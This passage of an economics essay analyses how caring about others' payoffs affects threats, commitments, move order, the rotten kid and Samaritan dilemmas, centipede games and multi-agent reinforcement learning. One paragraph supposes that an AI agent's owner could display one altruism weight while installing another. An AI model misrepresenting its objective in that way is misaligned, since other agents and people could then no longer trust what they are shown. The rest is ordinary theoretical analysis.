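If B is selfish, it gives in to demands below 4. With θ = 1/2, it gives in to demands below 9, so it can lose more than twice as much by conceding as it would from the punishment. The limit rises to 49 at θ = 0.9, and at θ = 1 there is no limit. Conceding only transfers payoff, so the total does not fall, but B's concern for the other agent makes it a much better target for threats.

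A's own weight on B's payoff still affects whether it makes the threat. Suppose A demands 3 and thinks B might refuse, perhaps because B has bound itself too. A selfish A gains from committing as long as the chance of refusal is below 75 per cent. This limit falls to 33 per cent at θ = 1/2 and to about 6 per cent at θ = 0.9, since a caring A gains little from the transfer and would greatly regret the punishment. A device that makes threats credible is therefore less dangerous when the agent using it cares about its target, even though that agent could use it just as effectively.

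The Effective Altruism Foundation discusses surrogate goals as a defence against threats. B, or an agent acting for B, would adopt an extra goal that B does not actually value, such as keeping a worthless token intact. If B responds to threats against the token as it would to threats against its real interests, and the token is slightly easier to threaten, A should threaten the token. If the threat fails and A carries it out, B loses nothing it values. For this to work, A has to believe that B will respond this way. B may also be tempted to protect the surrogate with another surrogate, making itself easier to threaten each time.

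Some games are unaffected by commitments of this kind. In *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) examine commitments that are irrevocable and can depend on the commitments of others. They have in mind smart contracts, blockchain programs that run automatically and that their creators can no longer control. In their simplest example, which works like the demand game, an agent gets another to hand over a coin by binding itself to trigger nuclear annihilation unless the other does so.

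A game is resilient if its subgame-perfect payoffs stay the same when the agents can make such commitments one after another, in any order. This is always true if every agent likes the same outcome best and the agents would reach it without commitments. Agents with full concern meet this condition when they move one at a time in full view of each other, since they all want the highest total and backward induction leads them to it. In the demand game, by contrast, A gains by committing to punish whenever its weight is below 1.

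Resilience can depend on small design details. Landis and Schwartzbach compare two escrow systems that hold a buyer's payment until a seller delivers. In one, the system checks automatically whether the seller sent the right item, and a buyer who falsely disputes delivery loses a deposit. The seller can commit to sending nothing unless the buyer commits to disputing, and a buyer who values the item enough will agree and forfeit the deposit. In the other, disputes go to an outside arbiter who sometimes makes mistakes. A false dispute might then succeed at the seller's expense, so the seller has no reason to provoke one, and the system is resilient.

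In the analysed version of the first system, the seller earns the same whether or not it makes the threat. The attack works only on the assumption that the seller will harm the buyer when it loses nothing by doing so. A seller that put even a tiny positive weight on the buyer's payoff would leave the buyer alone, so preferences decide the outcome in this case even though both sides have perfect commitment devices.

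Checking whether a game is resilient to commitments is computationally hard in general, although an efficient method exists for games with two agents who can see all previous moves. Landis and Schwartzbach also show that a game can withstand one committed agent but fail with two. Committing first is usually an advantage. In one of their examples, a third agent can protect the target of a threat by committing before the threatener, but can't help by committing last.

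### Commitments made at the same time

Agents that hurry to commit first may both commit before either knows what the other has done. The Effective Altruism Foundation compares this to Chicken and suggests that agents make more careful commitments. Each would demand a reasonable division instead of the whole prize, and would bind itself to carry out its threat only if the other rejects that division.

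Careful commitments work if the agents agree on what is reasonable. Suppose two agents can share 10, and each commits to accepting no less than what its own rule gives it. If A's rule gives each agent 5 and B's rule gives B 7 because B needs more, the demands add up to 12 and both agents get nothing. The Foundation acknowledges this weakness and suggests committing to a bargaining procedure with several rounds of offers rather than to a single division, though the agents would still have to choose the same procedure.

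People may avoid such clashes better than the theory predicts. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, report an experiment based on the ultimatum game, in which two people divided 12 euros. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing. In one version, the responder could first commit to a minimum share. A selfish responder should demand 10, leaving the proposer no better off than without a deal. In another version, both could commit at the same time. Every pair of demands that adds up to 12 and gives the proposer at least 2 is then an equilibrium, but a proposer who is unsure of the responder's demand does better to wait, so the theory again predicts that the responder takes 10.

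When only responders could commit, they asked for about half of the 12 euros or slightly more, and when both sides could commit, both tended to ask for half. By the later rounds, the subjects were getting nearly all the possible gains in both versions, while costly rejections continued in an ordinary ultimatum game. Commitments helped these subjects, but mostly because they shared an obvious standard and did not use their full bargaining power. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity explain the results best. If so, the subjects' preferences determined how they used their commitments, and agents without such preferences might behave more as the theory predicts.

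### Preferences as commitments

A preference can itself bind an agent. In *The Evolution of Morality and the Role of Commitment*, Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) develop an idea that the economist Robert Frank built on Schelling's work. An individual can benefit from being known as someone who will keep a promise even when keeping it is against their interest. They argue that honesty and vengefulness could have evolved this way, even among individuals who meet only once.

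In the earlier example, where A promises to return 2 of the 3 it makes from B's gift, B gives if it can tell that A is honest, and both gain 1. A dishonest A gets nothing because B does not trust it. If B cannot tell the two apart, a dishonest A does at least as well as an honest one, and keeps all 3 when B takes the risk. Akdeniz and van Veelen therefore hold that such dispositions can evolve only if others know who is committed. They also stress that the dispositions need not be kind. A responder known to reject low offers gets a larger share of the money without adding to the total, and some dispositions that benefit their holders leave the group worse off.

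The Effective Altruism Foundation notes that AI agents have the disadvantage of lacking evolved signals such as visible anger. But a designer might be able to show others an agent's objective directly. The designer could then choose the weight θ strategically, and the best choice may differ from how much the designer or owner really cares about other agents' payoffs.

In *Optimal Altruism in Public Good Provision*, Hahn and Ritz (2014) model two players who contribute to something that benefits both, such as lower carbon emissions. Each player has a true level of concern for the other's payoff, θ, but can first visibly commit to acting on a lower one, for example by delegating the decision to someone more selfish. When one player contributes more, the other has less reason to contribute and cuts back. Hahn and Ritz call the size of this cut, per unit of extra contribution, the leakage rate.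 They prove that unless both players have full concern for each other, each does best by acting more selfishly than it feels.

Suppose each player receives 12*X* − *X*²/2 from a total contribution of *X*, and contributing *x* costs the contributor *x*²/2. The leakage rate when the other player is selfish is then 1/2. If A has full concern (θ = 1), B has none (θ = 0), and both act on their true concern, the total payoff is 112.5. If A instead binds itself to act as though its θ were 1/2, A contributes less, but B contributes enough more to raise the total payoff to about 113.1. In this example, A's best acting weight is its true θ minus the leakage rate, so an A with a true θ of 1/2 should act as if it were entirely selfish.

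An owner who cares only about its own payoff might even make its agent spiteful, by giving it a negative weight on the other agent's payoff. Spite commits the agent to contributing less, which pushes the other agent to contribute more. If both owners in this example could choose any weight and show it to each other, each would choose about −0.38. Each would then get about 52, compared with 56 if both agents were selfish.

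The result reverses when one agent's effort makes the other's more productive. Suppose A's payoff from a joint project is *x* + *y* + *xy*/2 − *x*², where *x* is A's effort and *y* is B's, and B's payoff has the same form. Two selfish agents earn about 1.1 each. If their owners can choose and display the weights, each chooses θ = 1/3, because an agent that works harder encourages the other to do the same. Both then earn 1.5, compared with 2 under full concern. So even a selfish owner may want its agent to care about the other's payoff, but only if the other agent can see the weight and respond to it. If the weight is hidden, a selfish owner does best with θ = 0.

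All of this assumes that the agent acts on the weight it displays. An owner has reason to show one weight and install another, just as a dishonest A has reason to look honest. Whether language models can assure others that the two weights match depends partly on whether they keep their promises.

### Who enforces the commitment, and on what terms

The fourth view assumes that commitment devices work, but something has to make them work. Myerson observes that courts alone don't solve this problem, because officials also need a reason to punish those who break contracts and to leave others alone. He answers that officials keep their positions only while other people recognise their authority. People want to recognise the same officials as everyone else, so a society could have settled on different officials or rules. Myerson calls agreement on leadership "the coordination problem to solve all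 other coordination problems". Smart contracts reduce the need for officials, but their users still have to settle on the same platform and accept its records.

Reputation also depends on coordination. Myerson describes two players who face a Prisoner's Dilemma once and then a stag hunt. Defecting on a cooperator in the dilemma gains a player 20. In the stag hunt, the players can settle on a good equilibrium worth 50 to each or a bad one worth 20. If both expect the bad one to follow any defection, defecting gains 20 and then loses 30, so both cooperate. This threat is credible only because the stag hunt has two equilibria. If the later game had only one, the players would reach it whatever they had done before.

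Agents with perfect commitment devices must still agree on what to commit to. Suppose A submits the program described earlier, which cooperates 40 per cent of the time with a partner that always cooperates. B submits one that cooperates only with a partner certain to cooperate. Each program reads the other correctly, but neither's condition for cooperating is met, so both defect and both players get 1. Oesterheld's result does not help here, because it concerns programs that reach the same terms by different methods, and A and B want different terms.

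Caring about each other's payoffs can reduce this kind of disagreement. A prefers its lopsided terms, which give it 4.2 and B 1.2, only while its weight on B's payoff is below 2/3. Above that, the 1.8 that B loses compared with full cooperation outweighs the 1.2 that A gains, and A would rather submit B's program. But caring about each other does not settle terms that only divide a fixed total. With any weight below 1, each of the two cars still wants the compensation for taking the beachfront to favour itself as much as possible.

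## Does moving in turns cure the coordination problem?

The coordination problems in the second view arise because agents choose at the same time and have to guess what the other will do. If A moves first and B sees the move before choosing, B doesn't have to guess. A also needs no contract or published code to bind itself, because it can't take back a move it has already made. How much this helps depends on which problem the agents had at the start.

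### The two dilemmas, one move at a time

With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0 and θ = 1/2, the dilemma is a stag hunt when both agents choose at once. If A moves first, B's best reply is still to match A's choice, so A is choosing between mutual cooperation, worth 4.5 to it, and mutual defection, worth 3. A cooperates, B follows, and the total payoff is 6, the highest in the game. To sustain mutual defection, B would have to threaten to defect even if A cooperated, and B would not want to carry out that threat.

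If A knows how B will respond, only B's concern for A matters. B needs a θ of at least 1/3 to return A's cooperation, but even a selfish A will cooperate if it expects B to do the same, because it prefers 3 to 2. If A is unsure of B's response, a selfish A should cooperate only if it thinks B is at least 67 per cent likely to return the cooperation. An A with θ = 1/2 needs only 40 per cent, because it partly values what B gains by exploiting it. The same A needed to be 67 per cent sure of B when the two chose at once.

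Moving in turns does not produce mutual cooperation in the 5, 3, 1, 0 dilemma with θ = 1/2, which is Chicken when both agents choose at once. B's best reply is still to do the opposite of what A does, so A defects and B cooperates. A gets 5 and B gets 0, for a total of 5, when mutual cooperation would have given 6. More concern on A's side would hardly help. Even if A's θ were 0.9, A would defect, because B would defect if A cooperated.

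Moving in turns rules out mutual defection, which happens one time in nine when both agents randomise. But randomising also sometimes produces mutual cooperation, and its expected total of 5.1 is slightly higher than the 5 the agents get by moving in turns.

Moving in turns solves the problem when the agents agree on the best equilibrium and are only unsure whether they can trust each other to play it. In the exam game, a caring student who sees the other studying will study too, so the idle equilibrium disappears. If the agents disagree about who should yield, moving in turns gives the better role to whoever moves first, though the result may still be efficient. When the two cars have θ above 1/3, the first takes the motorway and the second takes the beachfront, and they reach the best possible total of 8.

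Moving in turns sometimes captures most of the possible gain even when the agents have no concern for each other. In the small undercutting game, with qualities from 0 to 10, two selfish agents that choose at once both end up at 0. If A chooses first, it picks 10 and B undercuts it only once, to 9, which gives A 7 and B 11. If B's concern for A is above 1/3, B matches A's 10 instead, which raises the total from 18 to the maximum of 20.

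The order of moves can also matter. In the lending game with θ = 1/2, A lends B a machine and B uses it for a big job that disrupts A's work, for a total payoff of 11. If A decides first, it foresees the big job and keeps the machine, and the total returns to 13. If B commits to the big job first, A still prefers to lend, and the total stays at 11. A does better here by moving before B can take advantage of its concern, though in other games a caring agent does better by waiting.

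### The rotten kid theorem

Becker (1974), in *A Theory of Social Interactions*, considers a family whose head cares enough about the others to give them money. Suppose a selfish member can take an action that lowers their own income by *b* and raises another member's by *c*. If *c* is larger than *b*, the family has more to share. If the head wants the selfish member to have more when the family has more, the head will then adjust the gifts so that this member ends up better off than before. A selfish member who foresees this takes the action. Becker calls this the rotten kid theorem, and concludes that one sufficiently loving member can lead everyone else to act as if they loved one another.

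A numerical example needs a head who gives. An agent with a constant θ below 1 never hands over money, since it gives up 1 to gain θ. But the inequality-averse agent described earlier, with β above 0.5, gives until the two payoffs are equal. Let A be such an agent, with 9, and let B be selfish, with 1. If nothing else happens, A gives 4 and each has 5. Now suppose B can do A a favour that lowers B's payoff by 1 and raises A's by 3. That leaves A with 12 and B with 0, so A gives 6 and each ends up with 6. B does the favour because it ends up with 6 instead of 5. B also has no reason to gain 2 by lowering A's payoff by 4, because the total would fall to 8 and B's share to 4.

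All this depends on A moving last. If A gives B the 4 beforehand, B has 5 and the favour would only reduce that to 4. Dijkstra (2007) writes in *Samaritan versus rotten kid* that Becker did not discuss the order of moves. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that the order matters, and cited King Lear, who gave his daughters everything first and then had nothing left to reward them with.

A must also still be giving at the end. Povey's (2018) lecture slides, *The Limits to Altruism*, include this condition in the theorem by requiring an "operative transfer". If B starts with 7 and A with 3, A gives nothing. The favour would leave them with 6 each and A would still give nothing, so B does not do it because it would lose 1.

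Becker adds that his conclusions can change if the head cares about only some of what the others enjoy, such as their money income. Suppose A again has 9 and B has 1, and B can earn 4 by doing work that is as unpleasant as losing 3. If A levels money and ignores effort, each has 7 when B works, but the effort lowers B's payoff to 4. B gets 5 by staying idle, so it doesn't work, although working would raise the total payoff from 10 to 11. If A instead levelled payoffs, including the effort, each would get 5.5 and B would work.

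### The Samaritan's dilemma

In 1975, the economist James Buchanan described the opposite danger, that a Samaritan who helps anyone in need gives others a reason to need help.

Suppose B has a broken machine, and a repair is worth 12 to it. B moves first and can either do the repair itself, which lowers its payoff by 3, or leave it to A, whose payoff would fall by 4. B is selfish, while A gives B's payoff half the weight of its own (θ = 1/2). If B leaves the machine broken, A's utility rises by 2 when it does the repair, because half of B's gain is 6 and A gives up 4. B foresees this and waits, so B gets 12 and A gets −4, for a total of 8. If A were selfish, it would not do the repair, so B would, and the total would be 9.

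The trap can occur even when B cares about A, because waiting is better for B as long as its weight on A's payoff is below 3/4. A steps in whenever its weight on B's payoff is above 1/3, so an A that cares fully about B is just as exposed. A could avoid the trap by moving first. If A goes somewhere it cannot be reached before B decides, B does the repair.

The repair game is another version of Chicken. In one equilibrium A helps and B waits, and in the other A stays away and B does the work. Buchanan called this the passive form of the Samaritan's dilemma. Sescon's *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma* also classifies the passive form as a hawk–dove game, which is another name for Chicken.

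Buchanan's active form is harder to escape. The table gives each side's ranking of the four outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the Samaritan's first.

| | Recipient works more | Recipient works less |
|---|---|---|
| Samaritan helps | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Samaritan does not help | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The Samaritan prefers to help whatever the recipient does, so the recipient works less. Sescon shows that this happens whoever moves first. A Samaritan that visibly refuses to help gets the recipient to work, but ends up with its third-best outcome instead of its second-best. To get its best outcome, it has to make a binding commitment to help only if the recipient works more. The recipient then has to choose between its second-best and worst outcomes, so it works. Without a binding commitment, the condition is not credible, because the Samaritan would still rather help a recipient that has worked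 less.

Buchanan thought people had become too soft to withhold help. According to an article in ProMarket, he wanted Samaritans to show "strategic courage", accepting the distress of withholding help now so that the recipient would make an effort later. When people lacked this courage, he looked to rules and institutions. One of his proposals, according to Sescon, was to hand the decision to an agent instructed to follow a strategy chosen in advance. Dughera and Marciano (2023), in *Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma*, find that more altruistic Samaritans are less likely to show strategic courage, which fits the third view, that concern weakens threats.

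Whether the result is a failure depends on the standard used. *Sado-Masochism in Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma. A Constitutional Perspective* argues that it is not, because the equilibrium is efficient. The equilibrium is efficient under the rankings in the table, since moving to the Samaritan's favourite outcome makes the recipient worse off. Another standard is total payoff, which cannot be calculated from rankings. In the repair game, where payoffs can be added, the total falls by 1.

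Sescon argues that the Samaritan's dilemma arises only when help substitutes for the recipient's own work. A farmer who receives more food than the family lacks may work fewer hours, but a farmer with spare land who receives a tractor and training may work more. If help is useful only when the recipient works, and the Samaritan wants to help only a recipient who works, the game is a stag hunt, and either side can solve it by moving first. In data on Philippine households, Sescon finds that gifts and transfers generally substituted for work but complemented it among people who worked long hours. This pattern fits his distinction, but we can't tell from hours of work whether anyone was counting on being rescued.

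### When should the caring agent move last?

Becker advises the caring agent to wait, while Buchanan advises it to act first. Dijkstra examines when each is right in games with one altruist and any number of selfish agents. He looks for the conditions under which the altruist gets its first best, the outcome it would choose if it controlled everyone's actions. His results cover every altruist whose objective rises smoothly with each agent's payoff, assuming it ends up giving something but not everything it could.

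An altruist that moves first gets its first-best outcome if and only if a small change in the selfish agent's action has no net effect on anyone else's payoff. The selfish agent then bears the full consequences of its action, so self-interest leads it to the choice the altruist wants. In Dijkstra's example, a recipient decides how hard to work after receiving a donation. The work affects only the recipient, so the recipient works as much as the donor would want. If the recipient chooses first, it works too little, because earning less makes each extra dollar worth more to the recipient and the donor therefore gives more.

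Having an altruist move last cures the problem provided that the selfish agents cannot change how much they gain for each unit of payoff the altruist gives up. In Dijkstra's rotten kid case, money is the only good, and each dollar the kid receives takes a dollar from the parent. The kid cannot change that rate, so it can get more only by increasing the family's total money. In the repair game, B can change the rate by fixing the machine. While the machine is broken, A can give up 4 to give B 12, but once B has fixed it, the same help is worth nothing.

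Bergstrom's *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem* (1989) had already shown by example that Becker's result fails without transferable utility, which roughly means that payoff can move between agents at a fixed rate. Dijkstra's condition is somewhat weaker because it allows the rate to change with how much the altruist gives, as long as the selfish agents cannot manipulate the rate.

The two conditions can both hold, or both fail. If a selfish agent's choice affects only its own money, both hold and the order doesn't matter. If its effort is tiring and also benefits the altruist, both may fail, and then neither order guarantees the altruist's first-best outcome. Dijkstra applies the same reasoning to a government that wants to maximise welfare. It should commit to a policy before people act if the Samaritan's conditions hold, and avoid committing if the rotten kid's conditions hold.

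### Taking or passing a growing sum

Many exchanges last more than two moves. In the centipede game, two players alternate turns. On each turn, a player either takes the larger part of a pile of money, which ends the game, or passes, which makes the pile grow. In this four-move example, the pile doubles with every pass.

| | A takes at move 1 | B takes at move 2 | A takes at move 3 | B takes at move 4 | Nobody takes |
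|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's payoff | 4 | 2 | 16 | 8 | 64 |
| B's payoff | 1 | 8 | 4 | 32 | 16 |

At move 4, a selfish B takes 32 instead of passing and getting 16. A selfish A foresees this and takes at move 3, so B should take at move 2 and A at move 1. The players get a total of 5, although 80 was available. Moving in turns doesn't solve the coordination problem here, because each player can see exactly how the other will behave and has good reason not to pass.

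The effect of moderate concern on the total payoff depends on which agent has it. If B's weight on A's payoff is at least 2/7, B passes at move 4, so even a selfish A will pass at every turn. The total is then 80. If B is selfish and A has the weight of 2/7, A passes at move 3, but B takes at move 4 and the total is 40. As in the rotten kid theorem, concern does the most good in the agent that moves last. But B gets 16 here, when it could have taken 32.

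People playing the centipede game rarely take the money on the first move. *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1992) tested the game with real money. According to the teaching site EconPort, the first player took the money immediately in 7 per cent of four-move games, 1 per cent of six-move games and 15 per cent of games with higher payoffs.

McKelvey and Palfrey explain the passing by supposing that players think there is a small chance of facing an altruist. According to Caltech's magazine, Engineering & Science (1994), even a selfish player then gains by passing for a while to pose as an altruist. This can work even against another selfish player, who may pass once in the hope of exploiting the supposed altruist on the next turn. Povey reports that McKelvey and Palfrey fitted their model to the data and estimated that players believed about 5 per cent of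 the population to be altruistic.

The four-move example shows how such a small belief can matter. Suppose each player thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the other is an altruist who always passes, and otherwise expects a selfish player. At move 3, a selfish A can take 16, or pass and get 64 if B also passes but 8 if B takes. A should therefore pass only if it thinks the chance that B is an altruist is at least one in seven, or about 14 per cent. That is more than 5 per cent, but A has already seen B pass once, which can raise its estimate.

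If a selfish B always passed at move 2, A would learn nothing from a pass and would take. If a selfish B never passed, a pass would prove B an altruist, so a selfish B would want to pass too. In equilibrium, a selfish B passes slightly less than a third of the time, which is just enough for a pass to raise A's estimate that B is an altruist from 5 per cent to one seventh. Counting altruists, B passes 35 per cent of the time at move 2. Passing at move 1 is therefore worth 6.9 on average to a selfish A, compared with 4 for taking, so A always passes. The chance that a player takes rises as the pile grows, from 65 per cent at move 2 to 86 per cent at moves 3 and 4. The expected total is almost 15, about three times what players get if both are known to be selfish, but less than a fifth of the maximum.

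According to Povey's slides, Andreoni and Miller reached a similar conclusion about repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with a known last round. They thought the best explanation for cooperation in these games was that a minority of people are true altruists and most others are building a reputation.

The belief in altruists cannot explain all the passing, however. *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games* describes experiments in which the total payoff stayed the same, so passing could not benefit the players as a group. Subjects still often did not play the equilibrium. A player who puts a weight below 1 on the other's payoff has no reason to give up a unit so that the other can gain one, so some of these passes were probably mistakes. Some passes in the original game may have been mistakes too. If so, a model that attributes every pass to altruism, or to the hope of meeting an altruist,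 overstates how much altruism players expect.

The belief may also depend on who is playing. Engineering & Science reports that Caltech's own students took the money so quickly that there was very little data on the later rounds. Players who are confident that everyone else is selfish and reasons well have no reason to pass. This is a problem for designers, because agents that prove to one another that they are selfish, perhaps by revealing their code, lose the gains that a little doubt would have brought them.

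### What to check in a given system

The last mover is the agent that makes the last choice that can still change the outcome, even if it is nominally the first to move. Suppose A moves first in the Chicken version of the dilemma but can revise its move after seeing B's. If A defects, B can defect too, and A will then back down because it prefers being a lone cooperator to mutual defection. The advantage passes to B because B is the first to make a move it can't take back. In the stag hunt, the same right to revise changes whose concern matters. A now needs a θ of at least 1/3, since it could otherwise switch to defection after B has cooperated, while B can be selfish.

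If the second agent can't see the first agent's move, moving in turns is equivalent to moving at the same time. In Chicken with θ = 1/2, B then gives way only if it thinks the probability that A has defected is at least one-third. A therefore benefits if B sees it defect, and B might do better if it could refuse to look and A could see that refusal. It also matters what the agents can observe about payoffs. When the giver evened out money without observing effort, its transfers gave the rotten kid a reason to stay idle.

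Whether agents can renegotiate is the hardest of these things to establish in advance. Side payments can undo some of the damage. In the Chicken version, B could pay A 2.5 to cooperate, if a contract bound them both. A would end up with 5.5 and B with 0.5, instead of 5 and 0, which restores the total of 6 but leaves A with almost all of it. In the repair game, A could pay B 3.5 to do its own repair. Both would be better off than if A did the work, but B would be paid for a repair it would have done anyway if A had been selfish.

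Renegotiation can also undo a useful commitment. Suppose A has signed a contract with B that forbids A to do the repair. If B leaves the machine broken anyway, both want to cancel the contract, since A's utility would rise by 2 and B's by 12. B can foresee this, so the contract does not deter B from leaving the machine broken. Povey's island game has the same weakness, which he handles by assuming that society resists the temptation to let offenders off. An actual system needs a way to enforce the commitment. A's commitment will hold if cancelling the contract requires the consent of a third party that has no interest in giving it, or if A is already out of reach by the time B has to decide.

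## Do agents trained on each other's rewards learn to coordinate?

The agents in the examples so far know the game and work out their best replies. A reinforcement learner has to discover both from experience. It becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned more reward than it expected, and in this way learns a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every situation the agent can observe.

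A designer can make a learner value another agent's payoff by adding θ times that agent's reward to the learner's own. With more than two agents, the designer must also decide whether to sum or average the others' rewards. In a group of five, a weight of 1 on the average is equivalent to θ = 1/4 for each of the other four agents.

High enough weights make the best outcome an equilibrium, but learners still have to find it.

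### Why selfish learners settle for the safe outcome

In a stag hunt, the good equilibrium exists even for selfish agents, but selfish learners often fail to reach it. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) explain why in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*. In their basic game, two agents get 2 each if both hunt, and an agent that forages gets 1 whatever the other does. They varied the payoff from hunting alone. Suppose it is −2.

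A selfish agent should then hunt only if its partner hunts at least 75 per cent of the time. New learners act roughly at random, so each might start by hunting half the time. At that rate, hunting earns 0 on average and foraging earns 1, so both agents learn to forage more often. Hunting then earns even less, and they end up foraging every time.

Mixing the rewards lowers the threshold. If an agent forages while its partner hunts, the partner gets −2 instead of 2, and a caring agent's training reward includes that loss, weighted by θ. In this game the threshold becomes 75 per cent divided by 1 + θ, which is 50 per cent at θ = 1/2 and 37.5 per cent at θ = 1. Two fully caring learners that start at 50 per cent therefore drift towards hunting. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that in two-agent stag hunts of this kind, raising either agent's weight enlarges the set of starting points from which both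 end up hunting.

One caring agent can be enough for both to learn to hunt. Suppose A has full concern for B, B is selfish, and both start by hunting 50 per cent of the time. At first A hunts more often and B less often. If A passes 75 per cent before B drops below 37.5 per cent, B starts hunting more often and both end up hunting. In experiments that compared weights of 0 and 1, Peysakhovich and Lerer found that one caring agent in a pair helped almost as much as two, though neither guaranteed success. Concern also helped in several grid games and an Atari game. Since both agents earn more when both hunt, even an owner interested only in its own agent's payoff can gain by making that agent care about the other's.

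Coordination was harder to improve in larger groups. When four agents each played only with a central fifth agent, making the central agent care about the others' payoffs had a large effect. Even several caring agents sometimes made no difference when all five played with one another, or when they played a weak-link game. In a weak-link game, each agent's effort reduces its own payoff, but the lowest effort in the group determines everyone's return. If each of the other four agents independently makes an extra effort half the time, all four do so about 6 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, a fifth agent's extra effort benefits nobody, so caring about the others gives it little reason to try.

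These results support the first view, that enough concern brings cooperation, but they are little evidence against the second. The stag hunt already had a bad equilibrium for selfish agents, and concern made it easier to avoid, whereas in the exam game concern created the bad equilibrium.

Depending on where they start, learners can also need a larger weight to reach mutual cooperation than to sustain it. In the 4, 3, 2, 0 dilemma, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium at θ = 1/3, but learners that begin by cooperating half the time drift towards it only if θ is above 0.6.

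### Learning to share work and restrain consumption

Researchers have also tried social rewards in longer games, especially Cleanup, the apple and river game described earlier. In 2018, Hughes and others trained agents using a version of Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequality aversion. Each agent kept a running total of everyone's recent rewards and lost training reward whenever it was ahead of or behind the others. According to *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), disliking being ahead leads agents to share the cleaning, while disliking being behind gives them a reason to punish those who take more.

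Full concern has been harder to learn from than the theory might suggest. Xu and colleagues trained seven agents in Cleanup, all with θ = 1. Agents trained on the plain sum of rewards eventually ate about 40 apples per episode in total, and only two of the seven learned to harvest. Agents trained on the sum of logarithms, which gives more credit for apples eaten by those who have few, reached about 120. Xu and colleagues suggest that agents trained on the plain sum struggle to learn which of their own actions helped, because their training reward rises whenever any agent eats, whatever they were doing themselves.

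Even with logarithms, full concern gave the worst result of the weights tested. A weight of 0.7 gave the best, and the total also dropped at 0.2, where agents had less reason to clean.

In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2022, not posted until July 2026), Wei, Ogura and colleagues trained pairs of agents in a version of Cleanup where half of all attempts to clean fail. When both agents trained on the average of their two rewards, which is equivalent to θ = 1, one did almost all the cleaning and the other took almost all the apples in all ten runs. These pairs earned 0.18 per step on average, compared with 0.12 for selfish pairs and 0.14 for inequality-averse ones. When the agents trained on Wei and colleagues' own reward, which combines a θ of about 2.3 with a preference for equal returns, both cleaned in nine of the ten runs and the average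 rose to 0.31.

In experiments that varied one part of the reward at a time, more concern led to more cleaning. A stronger preference for equality spread the work more evenly without increasing the total amount.

All these methods let each agent read the others' rewards, which is easy in a simulation but rarely possible outside one. In Mohamed and colleagues' method, each agent instead learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does, then applies the same predictor to what it sees others do. An agent that has learned that it gets a reward of 1 for eating an apple will estimate that another agent also gets 1 for eating an apple. These estimates replace the others' true rewards, either in the reward the agent is trained on or in the calculation of how far to adjust its policy after each action.

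The tests of the method included Escape Room, among other games. With five agents, three have to pull a lever in the same step, each losing 1, to open a door that gives 10 to every agent standing at it. The highest possible total is 17. Selfish learners never learn to pull the lever, so they get 0. An agent that pulls alone loses 1 and doesn't open the door, so nobody pulling is an equilibrium however much the agents value each other's payoffs. Some of the learners that relied on estimated rewards still reached 17, as did learners that saw the true rewards.

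However, the same agents gave up reward to pull the lever in every episode. Mohamed and colleagues tried to spread this loss by making agents value their own gains less if they had been ahead in earlier episodes. The agents then shared the role, but their total reward fell because they had no way to tell whose turn it was to pull, a kind of coordination problem that a convention could solve.

In Cleanup with five agents, the most productive learners saw the true rewards and cared about the others' average. They collected 1,530 apples, but the two poorest agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning and the poorest earned nothing. Inequality-averse agents that used estimates of those rewards collected about 12 per cent fewer apples, and each did about a fifth of both the eating and the cleaning. Caring agents did much better here than under Xu and colleagues' plain sum of rewards, possibly in part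 because they trained for 5 million steps instead of 300,000.

The third game was Commons Harvest, in which seven agents eat apples that grow back unless the agents strip a patch bare. The best learners that estimated each other's rewards collected twice as many apples in total as selfish learners. Learners that saw the true rewards collected even more, but almost all the extra apples went to one agent.

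Most of these studies chose weights by trying several and keeping the best. *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (Mehta and Shah, 2026) instead took its weight from human data. In its game, two agents take turns choosing between a safe payoff and a lottery for both of them. If the chooser picks the lottery and its partner gets less than the lottery's average, the chooser loses *w* times the shortfall. Mehta and Shah estimated *w* from 40 people's reports of their happiness, by comparing how a partner's loss affected people when they had made the choice themselves and when their partner had made it.

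Mehta and Shah's estimate was 1.118, and agents trained with it took the safe option 46 per cent of the time, close to the human rate of 48 per cent. The rate was 10 per cent for agents with no penalty and 40 per cent for those with *w* = 1. The match with humans may be due to chance, because the standard error of the estimate was more than six times the estimate itself and they trained each version only once. The experiment suggests that a guilt penalty can make learners more careful with a partner's payoff, but it does not test coordination because only one agent chooses at a time.

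### When one agent cares more than the other

An agent that cares about its partner may meet one that does not care in return. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues studied this case over 100 rounds of the 5, 3, 1, 0 dilemma in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026). In each round, an agent predicts the other's move and then chooses its own, with some randomness, using a fixed weight θ on the other's payoff. The agents do not learn from mixed rewards, so the experiment shows what happens when agents actually act on a constant θ.

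With equal weights, cooperation rose as follows.

| Weight θ of both agents | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 1 | 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which both cooperated | 1% | 5% | 20% | 53% | 83% | 99% |

This fits the theory fairly well, since agents in this game should always cooperate once θ is above 2/3. The change is gradual because the agents choose partly at random.

With unequal weights, the more caring agent could lose badly. An agent with θ = 1.5 cooperated almost constantly with a selfish partner that almost constantly defected, and earned 4.99 less per round than the partner. Better prediction did not prevent this, since against a program that always defected, the caring agent predicted the defections almost perfectly and still cooperated. At θ = 1.5, cooperating with a defector gives it a utility of 7.5, while defecting gives it 2.5. A reinforcement learner with this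 weight would presumably not learn to stop cooperating, because its training reward would be higher when the other agent exploited it.

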